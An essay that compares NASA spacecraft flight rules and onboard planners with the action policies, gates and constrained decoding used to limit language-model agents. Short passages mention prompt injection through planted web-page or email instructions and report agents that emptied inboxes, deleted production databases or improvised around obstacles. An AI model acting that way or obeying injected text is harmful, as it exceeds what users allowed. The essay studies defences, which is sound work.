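# Spacecraft planner constraints as a precedent for hard-coded action policies in language-model agents

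## Flight rules, planners and the limits placed on language-model agents

A flight rule is a written limit on how operators may use a spacecraft, such as a minimum warm-up time for a radio or a temperature below which an instrument must stay off. Engineers write these rules while they design and build a mission, and the operations team checks each batch of commands against them before sending it. On a few missions, engineers encoded the rules in planning software so that the spacecraft could act without a person reviewing each command. Developers now place comparable limits on language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model pursues a task by choosing a series of actions. They write policy code that blocks certain actions, constrain the text that the model can generate, and restrict what the agent's tools can do. The value of spacecraft planners as a precedent for these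 limits depends on what the encoded rules guaranteed and under what conditions.

### Flight rules and the checking of commands

*Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, by Barringer, Havelund and colleagues, lists eight rules from three NASA lunar missions. One requires operators to turn on a radio amplifier 300 seconds before they turn on the transmitter's modulator, so that the amplifier can warm up. Another forbids powering on an instrument when any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C. A third forbids firing the main thrusters in fine point mode, when the control system holds the craft steady for precise measurements. Software can check the amplifier rule using only the times in the command list, but to check the temperature rule it needs a current reading from the craft.

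Each rule is stored in a spreadsheet or database with its rationale, subsystem, mission phase and severity class. The amplifier rule is class B because breaking it would mean losing data that the mission needs for full success but not for its minimum goals.

Some flight rules come from hazard analysis, and others record known defects. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes how analysts at NASA's Johnson Space Center first write up a hazard, for example that exhaust from a shuttle thruster could break one of the space station's solar arrays during docking. The operations staff then respond with a procedural step (turn the arrays away), a flight rule (verify that they face away) or crew training. According to *FRESH*, the documentation of a rule checker from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, flight rules typically include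 problems that engineers found in development and did not fully fix before launch. A mission can have hundreds or thousands of flight rules. They cover the hazards that somebody foresaw or that testing happened to expose.

The team sends the craft a command sequence, a list of low-level commands with their times and arguments. The easiest checks are whether each command exists, has the right number and type of arguments, and uses values in the allowed range. *Command Errors* recommends running these checks on every command file as early as possible. Other software checks what the commands would do. SEQ_GEN, described in Tech Briefs' *Software for sequencing spacecraft actions*, turns a file of requested actions into commands, predicts their effects on the craft and warns when the sequence breaks a rule.

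The code for checking a single rule can be short. Barringer and colleagues print a program for the thruster rule that reads the command log line by line. It stores the pointing mode whenever a command sets it, and adds a violation to its report if a thruster fires while the stored mode is fine point. The printed loop stops one entry before the end, so it would miss a forbidden firing in the last entry unless the log always ends with a harmless one. Software like this is a plan checker, which tests a finished plan but takes no part in producing it.

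People still handle what the software cannot resolve. NASA JPL uses its checker to filter thousands of rules, often leaving 20 to 50 for a person to review. These tend to depend on conditions such as whether the craft is in safe mode, which a person on shift knows immediately but a programmer finds tedious to encode. For critical events, the laboratory also requires a testbed run, an internal review, an external walkthrough and the operations manager's approval. Hayden and Tumer note that the manager can also approve waivers, so a flight rule is binding unless a named person waives it.

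Automated checking catches mistakes. LADEE, a NASA mission that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014, ran its daily command sequences through a checker built on TraceContract, the rule language that Barringer and colleagues had proposed. The University of Manchester's *Rule-based analysis for talking to spacecraft* reports more than 250 sequences over the mission, with safety issues in roughly half. The university wrote that account to show the impact of its own research, and the account doesn't grade the issues by severity. The fraction also appears to rest on an engineer's recollection ("perhaps every other command sequencing cycle"). Even so, the issues arose with trained staff commanding a spacecraft they knew well.

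### Planners and domain models

A planner is software that searches for a timed set of activities that meets given goals without breaking any of its encoded constraints. It uses a domain model, a formal description of the spacecraft's activities, states and resources, and the constraints among them. Such planners are symbolic, meaning that people write the model in an explicit notation that others can read and dispute.

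The Remote Agent planner, which ran aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, built its plans out of tokens, each representing an activity, state, resource or goal over a period of time. The tokens lie on parallel timelines, such as one for the probe's attitude and another for the camera. According to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000), the planner's constraints require that if token A is in the plan, the plan must also contain a token B that stands in the temporal relation R to A. In logical notation, this is A → B ∧ R(A, B).

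*Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, by Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, uses the example of a rule that all of a rover's instruments must be stowed when it moves. As a flight rule, this is a line in a text document. In temporal logic it becomes G(moving → stowed), where G means "at every moment". In a domain model it can become a constraint that any "going" token needs a "stowed" token covering the same period. A planner that adds a drive must then find time to stow the instruments first, and if it can't, it backtracks and tries another arrangement.

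NASA used a ground-based planner called MAPGEN for the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, explains that people had previously made plans by hand and used software mainly to simulate them and flag violations. MAPGEN enforced its constraints during editing. When a user moved one activity, the program shifted others to keep the plan valid. A staff member still had to defend each plan at an approval meeting, and users rarely chose to have the program plan everything automatically, partly because they found the results hard to explain. The model also left out much of what made a plan good.

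On Deep Space 1, nobody could intervene between the end of planning and the start of execution. The encoded rules had to replace human review of each plan during flight, so engineers reviewed and tested the model beforehand.

### Three conditions for a correct plan

Smith and colleagues give three conditions for that exchange to be sound: the domain model must entail the requirements, the planner must enforce the model, and the requirements must be complete and correct. The first two form a short argument. Let M be the constraints in the domain model and R the requirements, and let "π satisfies M" mean that plan π breaks none of the constraints in M.

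- **Entailment:** every plan that satisfies M also satisfies R.
- **Enforcement:** every plan that the planner outputs satisfies M.
- **Therefore:** every plan that the planner outputs satisfies R.

The conclusion follows however the planner searches, but it establishes only that the plan satisfies R, a list of requirements that people wrote. Concluding that the plan is safe requires a further premise, that every plan satisfying R is safe, and work on the model or the planner cannot supply it. An engineer could define safety formally and prove that R implies it, but that definition would be another list of requirements that might not cover every hazard. Someone who knows the spacecraft has to judge whether it does. R can also forbid safe plans, and the argument will not reveal that either.

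Two of these conditions failed at once on the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, though in its landing software and not in a planner. The software was designed to shut off the descent engine when a touchdown sensor signalled contact. The sensor gave a false signal as the landing legs deployed, and the engine stopped about 40 metres above the surface. According to Hayden and Tumer's table of mishaps, engineers had failed to pass down a requirement to disable the touchdown monitor while the legs deployed, which is a failure of entailment. The shutdown conditions also included no altitude check, which looks more like a gap in the requirements.

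Even the formal part is hard to establish. Smith and colleagues thought entailment could be proved for some requirements but was almost certainly undecidable in general, so they tested the planner instead. They wrote a small second set of requirements in first-order logic, had spacecraft engineers validate the English versions, and automatically checked sample plans against the logic. They conceded that the requirements might be incomplete and the translations wrong. They also counted it as a failure when the planner found no plan in the time allowed. This check is needed because a planner that never produces a plan would satisfy the argument above.

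### Language-model agents and where a limit can sit

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an agent as a language model paired with tools, which are functions that gather information or change something in the world, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. A control program called the harness gives the model the task and a record of earlier steps, called the trace. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the trace, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task complete.

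The language model has learned to make these choices from data, without a domain model, and nothing in the loop itself ensures that a call suits the task. Tiffany and colleagues note that agents have emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. Sometimes an attacker causes such failures through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. They can also happen without an attacker, when the agent misreads a result or improvises its way around an obstacle.

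A developer can enforce a limit while a language model is generating text. Constrained decoding removes, at each step, the tokens (fragments of text, unrelated to a planner's tokens) that would break a formal constraint. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces rules about the order of calls and the state of the system this way, as the agent writes each tool call. This approach comes nearest to a planner, which never outputs a plan that violates its own model.

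A gate, which is a program between the agent and its tools, can also enforce the limit by allowing or blocking each proposed call. In *NOMOS* (2026), the gate's decision depends only on the tool, its arguments and a store of facts. Only the results of real tool calls and the user's messages can add to that store, so if an injected instruction leads the agent to assert that the user has approved a transfer, the assertion does not affect the decision. A gate resembles a plan checker, except that it checks one call at a time, after earlier calls have taken effect, rather than the whole sequence before anything happens. The gate in *Agentao* (2026) can ask for confirmation as well as allow or deny a call, and the closest equivalent to asking for confirmation in mission operations is the waiver.

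The limit can also be part of the tool or its environment, as with read-only access to a disk or a machine with no network. *Agentao* has a separate layer of such limits for shell commands and file access, below its permission checks. Spacecraft teams similarly spread their flight rules across several places. Barringer and colleagues list onboard software, written procedures, limits in the command database and ground checkers, and some rules appear in more than one for redundancy.

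The formal argument has the same structure when a gate replaces the planner. Entailment now means that any trace the policy allows meets the requirements, and enforcement means that every call passes through the gate and the gate applies the policy correctly. Neither condition depends on how the model chooses its calls. Tiffany and colleagues assume an attacker who can make the agent propose any call, and ask what their policy would still allow. They must also assume that nothing bypasses the gate and that the tools behave as documented. A learned generator is therefore less of a problem for the comparison than it first appears, and less of a problem than the requirements.

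### The deletion rule

A single rule can show this in both settings: delete stored data only after confirming that a copy exists elsewhere. For a spacecraft, this means clearing the recorder only after a successful downlink, the transmission of its contents to Earth. In an office, an agent may delete a file only after the backup system has confirmed a copy. The rule is a simplified illustration and does not come from any mission's database. In logical form:

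for every item d and time t, deleted(d, t) → there is an earlier time t′ with confirmed(d, t′).

This rule has the same form as a constraint in the Remote Agent planner, with the deletion as A, the confirmation as B and "before" as the relation. It also matches the simplest of the common rule patterns that NASA JPL lists, "Do not send command X in condition Y". JPL has found that a computer can easily check the command in such a rule, but that difficulties arise with the condition.

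The problem here is the word "confirmed". When a spacecraft finishes transmitting, it has no evidence yet that a ground station received the data, so the confirmation has to come from the ground. In the office, a gate built like the one in *NOMOS* would accept the backup tool's result and ignore the agent's statement that the backup is done. But even when entailment and enforcement are both correct, the requirement is incomplete. If someone edits the file after the backup, the formula still holds, so the gate allows the deletion and the edits are lost.

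"Deleted" is also hard to define for an office agent. An engineer can go through a spacecraft's command list and find the commands that erase the recorder, but an office agent might overwrite the file with an empty one or run a script that removes the folder containing it. A rule that names only the delete tool covers neither case.

### Two senses of precedent

Flight rules could be a direct precedent for agent policies if the designers of those policies took their methods from spacecraft operations. They could also be a comparable earlier case, since the people who wrote them faced a similar problem and their results count as evidence whether or not anyone copied their methods.

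Agent policy languages are loosely related to spacecraft flight-rule checkers but show little direct descent from them. They draw mainly on access control, which governs what a program may touch, and on runtime verification, which checks the events of a running program against a formal specification. Tiffany and colleagues present their system as a descendant of reference monitors, which check each action of a program against a policy, and of filters on the requests that programs make to an operating system. They take their notation, regular expressions, from runtime verification. The title of *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) reflects the same origins. Few if any papers in this field cite flight rules directly. The nearest link is indirect. Tiffany and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on runtime-verification languages by Klaus Havelund and Giles Reger,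 and Havelund helped to write the flight-rule checker used on LADEE.

Work that combines the two fields usually puts the agent on a spacecraft. The survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a language model propose a sequence of actions, that deterministic tools verify its physical feasibility, and that flight software or ground operators give the final authorisation, using safety classes fixed in advance. This follows existing mission practice, except that a language model writes the plan, and it still benefits from engineers' ability to simulate the spacecraft's physics.

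For agents on Earth, the comparison can rest only on similarity, and Tiffany and colleagues raise an objection that applies to it, though they don't discuss spacecraft. Rules fixed in advance suit a program whose purpose is known in advance, but a general-purpose agent's purpose depends on the task. Sending money is right if the user asked the agent to pay a refund, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. They propose having a separate language model write a new policy for each task. Some rover rules also changed from day to day. Bresina and colleagues describe "daily constraints" that users entered for each day's plan, such as keeping atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart. But people wrote those constraints, and they recorded what the scientists wanted that day, not what might damage the rover. The objection applies most strongly to rules about whom an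 agent may pay or write to. It hardly applies to the deletion rule, which makes sense for almost any task, except when the user wants a file deleted with no copy left anywhere.

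## Remote Agent, 1999: rules built into an onboard planner

Remote Agent was a set of artificial-intelligence programs that controlled Deep Space 1, a NASA probe built to test new technology, during two runs in May 1999. Operators sent it goals instead of a command sequence. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, lists only two goals for the flight: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine.

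Remote Agent had three programs. The planner turned the goals into a plan, the executive broke the plan into commands and issued them, and a diagnosis program inferred from sensor readings which parts of the spacecraft were working. The planner's flight rules were in its domain model, which engineers wrote separately from the search code. Bernard and colleagues argue that this made the rules easier for mission engineers to read and verify than in ordinary flight software, which mixes rules with control code.

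### How the planner built a plan

A single token often needed several others. For example, a token for thrusting with the ion engine needed one engine-standby token that ended exactly when the thrust began and another that began exactly when it ended. The thrust token used 2,416 watts of power and also needed a pointing token, for the same heading, that covered the whole period of thrust. The pointing token itself needed a legal turn towards that heading beforehand and a legal turn away afterwards.

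The planner started from an incomplete plan containing only the craft's current state and the goals for the next period. It then worked through the tokens whose requirements the plan did not yet meet, linking each to existing tokens or adding new ones, which often brought further requirements. It backtracked chronologically, always undoing the most recent choice first. It queried other programs for some facts. The navigation software supplied the list of asteroids to photograph, and the attitude-control software calculated how long each turn would take.

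The model defined 11 executable activities, which Smith and colleagues describe as commanding the engine and the camera, turning the craft and injecting simulated faults. Each flight plan contained 15 to 25 such activities, 50 to 80 tokens and 90 to 134 constraints. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan on the craft's computer.

As an illustration only, since none of Remote Agent's timelines tracked stored data, the deletion rule could read:

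Delete(d) → Copy_Confirmed(d) ∧ contained_by(Delete(d), Copy_Confirmed(d))

The deletion must fall within the period covered by a Copy_Confirmed token, which represents the state "a copy of d is confirmed". Containment is stricter than the relation "before". It also protects data that someone edits after the backup, provided the model ends the token whenever d changes.

A planner with this rule and a goal of freeing storage would add a downlink before any deletion, much as Remote Agent added a turn before a thrust. But the confirmation in the plan would only be a forecast, so the executive would still have to wait for the real confirmation before deleting anything.

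### The plan checker and its two specifications

During ground testing, engineers ran the planner's output through a plan checker that Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe. It loaded a plan's tokens into a database and tested each constraint with a query. The model had over 200 temporal constraints, counting every clause separately, and Feather and Smith expected them to keep changing, so they automated the translation from constraint to query. One constraint required every idle period in the engine's schedule to run straight into a period of thrust. As a query, this becomes:

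for every x, Idle(x) → there is a y with Thrust(y) ∧ meets(x, y)

Here meets(x, y) means x ends at the instant y begins. For each idle period, the checker either identified the thrust period that satisfied the constraint or reported that there was none. A typical plan took about two minutes to check.

Checking a plan is easier than finding one because the plan is already fixed. To test the constraint above, the database only has to compare idle periods with thrust periods. A plan of 80 tokens has at most 6,400 ordered pairs, so checking 200 constraints of this form takes at most about 1.3 million comparisons. A planner has to choose which tokens to add and where to put them, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each choice. Ten successive decisions with five options each give almost ten million combinations. Smith and colleagues point out that, because of this growth, there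 will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time. A checker doesn't have to search, so it can be a much simpler program.

A plan with no thrusting satisfies every constraint on thrusting, so a "pass" from the checker could still be misleading. The checker reported such cases separately. It also listed constraints that extended past the end of the plan and left something for the next plan to satisfy. The planner recorded its reasons for each activity, and the checker compared these with the constraints it found applied to the plan. This comparison helped Feather and Smith find mistakes in the checker and confirm that the planner had reached the right result for the right reasons.

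These tests checked whether the planner enforced its model, which is one of the three conditions for a correct plan, but they could not show that the model was right. If an engineer had left out the rule against taking pictures while thrusting, the planner could have produced plans that broke the rule, and the checker would have passed them because its queries came from the same model. The separate requirements in first-order logic guarded against this. A missing rule could go unnoticed only if those requirements also omitted it and the engineers who reviewed them missed the omission.

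The database also helped catch mistakes in rules that the modellers had split into several constraints because the planner's language could not express them directly. The query language was more general, so Smith could often write the original rule as a single query. Running that query on finished plans tested whether the constraints together enforced the rule.

Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, warns that specifications written for verification are also suspect and may need verification. Writing two descriptions of the same rules makes it less likely that both omit the same one. On Deep Space 1, however, the descriptions were not fully independent, because the planning team had drafted the requirements that the spacecraft engineers reviewed.

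### The test campaign

Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera switch and the duration of turns, and picked a few values for each. Even these values allow about 30 billion combinations, including some that the rules make impossible. The team used two designs to choose among the combinations.

The all-values design started with an input known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time until every value had appeared. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases. When a case failed, the changed parameter was the likely cause. The all-pairs design changed many parameters at once, so that every pair of values appeared in at least one case. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the method remains practical for large systems, but the causes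 of failures are harder to trace.

The campaign had 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface tests twice. A full test cycle took about six work-weeks. Running the cases and the checker took half a day of that. Updating and debugging the tests took three weeks, mostly because the model and the interfaces kept changing, and reviewing the results took another week and a half.

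Remote Agent's test campaign had a few hundred distinct cases and a few thousand runs. Feather and Smith write of checking "thousands of test cases", but they are probably counting repeated runs. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team ran 269 planner tests for each of six software releases, or about 1,600 runs. They also ran more than 300 tests of Remote Agent's components on a low-fidelity testbed, again for six releases, for a total of over 3,400 runs. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, puts the number of runs on Earth at about 3,000.

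The two designs did much better on some kinds of bug than on others, as the counts from Smith and colleagues show:

| Type of bug | Found by all-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways | Share found by the two designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |

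Together, the designs found 88% of the bugs in the first two rows and about half of those in the last two. The team had chosen the cases to exercise the domain model, and these cases tested the engine and interfaces largely as a by-product. The percentages leave out bugs that nobody found, so the true shares were probably lower.

One bug depended on three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the duration of the turn from the thrust heading to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing covers every pair of values but not every triple, and the team found this bug by chance during software integration. The dangerous combinations could have been identified from an equation relating the three values, but the test generator did not use the model's structure, so it could not find them.

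Smith and colleagues also had no coverage metric, a measure of how much of the domain model a set of tests exercises, and knew of none for planners. They chose many of the test values by intuition and sometimes chose poorly. The longest turn they tested lasted 20 minutes, but Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that real turns could take over an hour.

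In March 1999, two months before the flight, the mission's managers imposed new restrictions that forced the team to replace a six-day scenario with a two-day one. This removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to backtrack more and sometimes ran out of time. The team could not redo the whole test suite, so they used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 cases with start times at, near or between them. These tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. The team prepared a contingency procedure for that case.

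The managers also wanted the camera left on, because they worried about the thermal effects of turning it off. The team enforced this late rule by simulating a fault that made the camera's switch appear stuck throughout the run. In other cases they left a known problem in the model and wrote a flight rule to avoid triggering it, since even a small change to the model required laborious re-testing. So even on this mission, some of the rules that kept the planner safe were outside its domain model.

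### The failure in flight

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. The planner's first search backtracked far more than it had in a rehearsal the day before, which alarmed the team. They later found that the list of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. The plan was still correct. After the simulated camera fault, the planner produced a new plan, and Smith and colleagues report that it showed no faults during the experiment.

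About 20 hours into the run, the ion engine kept thrusting when it should have stopped, because the executive had stopped carrying out the plan and never sent the shutdown command. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so operators used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run. The run had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives, and a six-hour run that Friday met the rest. The team had written a fix by then, but the mission's managers chose not to send it. They thought it had not been tested enough and that the fault was unlikely to recur in six hours.

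Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the cause in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two threads, parts of the executive that ran at the same time, signalled each other about events. One thread checked for a new event and, if there was none, slept until the next signal. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the thread missed it. The other thread was then waiting for a signal from the sleeping one, so neither could continue. The code needed to put the check and the wait in a critical section, which other threads cannot interrupt. The fault required such precise timing that it had never appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing.

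The same group had found this kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier. They had reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and analysed it with SPIN, a model checker, which explores the states a model can reach, including those that arise only when threads run in an unusual order. The analysis found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. But this was a feasibility study that covered only part of the executive. After the study ended, engineers wrote the code that later failed in flight. After the failure, the group identified the suspicious code by reading it and reproduced the deadlock with a model checker, without help from the team that had debugged it.

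The planner's constraints described the spacecraft's engine, camera, attitude and power, but not the executive's threads. It is hard to imagine a flight rule that would have described them. A better domain model would have produced the same plan, and the executive could still have frozen. The three conditions make a plan correct, but a safe flight also depends on the software that carries out the plan. Bernard and colleagues similarly concluded that validating the model was not enough, and that the reasoning engines and the interfaces between them also needed thorough testing, with formal methods where appropriate.

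Friday's run exposed a different weakness when a message about the state of the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, leaving the software with a false record of what the engine was doing. The error was harmless, but software can apply a rule about the craft's state only to the state it has recorded. Likewise, the planner would apply the deletion rule to a false record if it received a false confirmation.

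The mission's protection against such faults was outside Remote Agent. Ground operators or the spacecraft's own fault-protection software could shut Remote Agent down with a single command. This was a simple form of layered checks, which a later mission developed much further.

### What a modelled generator makes possible

Every activity in a plan had to come from the domain model, so engineers could go through the list of activities and ask what each one might do to the spacecraft. But the planner could schedule an activity that ran a file of low-level commands, which let operators bypass the model. The team also used such files to inject the simulated faults. The planner's constraints governed when a file ran but not what was in it. A finite list of actions therefore gives much less assurance when one of them is running a script, and many language-model agents have a tool for running scripts.

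When the planner found no plan, it failed explicitly and sent the executive nothing to execute, not even a half-finished plan. A timeout could mean either that the goals were impossible or that the search had been too slow. At the start of a run, or after a fault it could not repair, the executive put the craft into a standby state before requesting a plan, and the craft could stay in that state indefinitely. This worked because Deep Space 1 was cruising and could wait. Bernard and colleagues considered the planner too slow for situations that required a response within seconds or a few minutes.

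The planner's inputs also had a known structure, which made systematic testing possible. Every goal was a record with fixed fields, such as a target number or an exposure time, so Smith and colleagues could calculate that 140 parameters would describe any mission profile with up to three goals of each type. With three values for each parameter, an all-pairs design would need only 175 cases, but it would miss some bugs that depend on three or more parameters. Deep Space 1's flight managers found the actual tests convincing enough to approve the experiment, although Smith and colleagues admitted that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability. Engineers have since added data from real operations to designed test cases, and Chien reports that the tests of the Perseverance rover's onboard planner included about a year of the rover's own data.

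## Earth Observing One, 2003 to 2017: the same hazard guarded at four levels

Earth Observing One (EO-1) was a NASA satellite that took images of Earth from an orbit 705 km up. NASA launched it in November 2000 to test new cameras and operated it until 2017. In 2003, after it had met its original goals, engineers began uploading the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a set of programs that searched new images for events such as eruptions, floods and the break-up of sea ice. When the programs found one, they could schedule more images of the place without waiting for instructions from the ground. Remote Agent had controlled its probe for only a few days, but EO-1's operators adopted the new software as their primary operations system in November 2004, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*.

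*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues) defines agent safety as ensuring the health and continued operation of the spacecraft, which mattered more than completing every task. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) calls a missed image an unfortunate but tolerable failure. The team concentrated its limited testing on failures that could endanger the satellite.

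### The control chain

A planner called CASPER received goals from ground staff or the image-analysis programs and took tens of minutes to schedule activities to meet them. An executive called SCL expanded each activity into commands and responded to events within seconds. SCL sent the commands to the satellite's original flight software through a small program called the software bridge. *Practical Planning & Scheduling* (Chien, 2009) gives an example in which the goal of imaging Kilauea, a volcano in Hawaii, becomes a list of timed commands that set reaction wheel speeds and turn the satellite towards the volcano.

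Unlike Remote Agent's planner, CASPER kept a full plan and repaired it. Tran, Chien and colleagues describe in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* how CASPER responds when new observations would overfill the satellite's data recorder. It picks this conflict from its list and chooses a repair: add an activity that frees memory, remove an observation, or move one. To move one, it selects the observation and a new start time, then checks for remaining conflicts and repeats the process until none remain. Dropping an activity is therefore an ordinary way for CASPER to satisfy a constraint.

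The satellite's small computer limited how far ahead CASPER could enforce its constraints in detail. A single observation involved more than 78 activities, and a week could include 100 observations. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) estimates that a detailed plan for a week would have needed 224 MB of memory. CASPER had 32 MB, so it planned in detail only about six hours ahead and represented later observations more abstractly, without working out all the interactions between their commands.

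SCL checked a command's prerequisites just before sending it, then checked that the flight software had received it and, after a delay, that it had had the expected effect. SCL had detailed information about the satellite's current state, such as whether an instrument cover was open, but generally no forecast. CASPER predicted future states from its model, so it could detect that the recorder would fill up tomorrow. Much like SCL, a gate that checks an agent's tool calls one at a time can check the current state but generally has no forecast.

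The bridge gave operators a single place to cut off every command from the new software. The flight software beneath it treated SCL's commands like commands from the ground. Its fault protection could reject a dangerous command from either source, or put the satellite into a safe state until people had assessed the problem. The new programs also ran on the data recorder's processor, not the main one, so a crash would usually mean losing only some images (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006, *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*).

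Before this, people scheduled images, downlinks and manoeuvres by hand, resolved the conflicts and uploaded a command sequence every day. Afterwards, they uploaded goals instead. JPL says the change saved about $1 million a year.

### Two hazards at four levels

The team tried to guard against each hazard at every level where this was feasible. Tran and colleagues publish the safeguards for two hazards:

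| Level | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations procedure | For each turn-on command, find the next turn-off command and verify that the gap is within the limit | Verify the satellite's orientation whenever the instrument covers are open |
| Planner (CASPER) | Use a high-level activity that contains both commands, no further apart than the limit | Schedule manoeuvres only when the covers are closed |
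| Executive (SCL) | Monitor how long the instrument has been on, and turn it off if the time is too long | Block manoeuvre scripts while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it stays on too long | Put the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

The time limits in the first column were set because the instruments tended to overheat. Hyperion, the camera that supplied the onboard image analysis, could stay on for 19 minutes, and the satellite's other main camera for 60. The operations procedure works like a plan checker, searching a finished command list for a turn-on without a timely turn-off. CASPER does not need to search, because its activity always includes both commands. The procedure and the planner would both approve a correct plan whose turn-off command later failed, but SCL and the flight software would still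 catch the problem, because they measure how long the instrument has actually been on.

For the second hazard, the planner and the executive apply a stricter rule than necessary. They forbid every manoeuvre with open covers, even one that turns the cameras away from the sun. This makes the rule easy to check, since the software needs only the state of the covers and not the position of the sun. The rule relies on the cameras pointing at the Earth whenever the satellite isn't manoeuvring. The flight software tests for the danger itself, so it would still react if they didn't.

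Chien and colleagues argue that the satellite may still be protected if one of the layers malfunctions. How much protection the extra layers add depends on whether they fail for different reasons, and they don't help against a hazard that nobody anticipated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four checks misses a hazard one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss it one time in 10,000. If two of the checks contain the same mistake and always fail together, the figure rises to one in 1,000.

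CASPER and SCL could share some mistakes, because the engineers generated many of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, as Remote Agent's team had done for its plan checker. Cichy and colleagues print an example from a routine for calibrating Hyperion. According to the comment above the rule, the instrument's cover must be open, but the code requires it to be closed, and the generated SCL check repeats both. The code may well be right and the comment wrong, since some calibrations need a closed cover. But if the code was wrong, SCL would have enforced the same error as CASPER. The flight software's fault protection was a more independent check, because it was older and had a separate origin.

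The operations level was also weaker than the table suggests. Ground staff could check a sequence before uploading it, and the team ran planned observations on test computers first. But when CASPER changed the plan in orbit, nobody could review the new version before it ran. In those cases only the three software levels protected the spacecraft, and JPL accordingly describes the safety checks as triple redundant.

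### How the engineers gathered the rules

EO-1 had been flying for about three years when the experiment began, so the engineers had records of how people operated it. They started with mission reports and operations documents, which showed the activities involved in taking an image and sending it to Earth. A formal operations document gave limits such as the 19 minutes for Hyperion. The operations team supplied spreadsheets of timing rules, many of which set the start of a downlink activity relative to when a ground station acquired or lost the satellite's signal. The engineers also read the list of fault monitors, the onboard tests that detect abnormal states. They reasoned that acceptable operations should never trigger a monitor, so each monitor implied a limit that the planner should respect.

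The engineers then used the satellite's history to look for gaps in the model. They gave CASPER past image requests and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint that the operators had followed. The engineers made the same comparison with telemetry, the measurements the satellite sends back, and played recorded telemetry through the new software to see how it would react. They corrected the model and repeated the process several times.

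This comparison can uncover unwritten rules that operators follow, but not rules for situations that never arose in past operations. Developers who turn a company's written policies into rules for an agent could use the same method if the company has kept good records of past cases.

Satellite engineers and operators next checked the models for wrong numbers and assumptions in tabletop reviews. In a separate safety review, experts on each subsystem, such as power, guidance, the recorder and Hyperion, listed the ways that commands issued by the software could damage the satellite. They considered a safeguard at each of the four levels for every hazard, and the team implemented all those that took reasonable effort.

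Testing could cover only a tiny part of what might happen. In *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Cichy and colleagues identified 38 parameters that a test could vary. Even with only two values for each, there are 2³⁸ combinations, or about 270 billion. The team borrowed Remote Agent's approach of varying parameters one at a time and in pairs, then added random cases and simulated changes to the satellite's state during a run.

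The team also planned to give the software control in stages. SCL would first run on board with its commands blocked at the bridge and sent to the ground for inspection. The team would then generate plans on the ground and upload them. After that, CASPER and SCL would run on board in a "shadow" mode, still unable to send commands, so people could check what the software would have done. The team planned to give the software full control in July 2003, but it did not take its first calibration image by itself until October 2003, or its first science images until early 2004.

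### What went wrong in flight

Tran and colleagues sort the in-flight problems into modelling errors, ordinary software bugs, operator actions, and hardware faults. Modelling errors, mistakes in how CASPER or SCL represented the satellite, were the most common. The team attributes many of these errors to the lack of a high-fidelity testbed, which forced it to rely on simulators with several wrong assumptions.

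On 15 July 2004, the satellite was due to send all its stored images to a ground station and then clear its recorder. SCL never started the downlink. Its model required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at the correct level before the transmitter could be switched on, but those readings only became valid after it was on. The condition could therefore never be met:

switch_on(t) → correct_reading(t), but correct_reading(t) → already_on(t).

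Testing had not exposed the mistake because the testbed had no transmitter. Its simulator always reported the readings of one that was already on.

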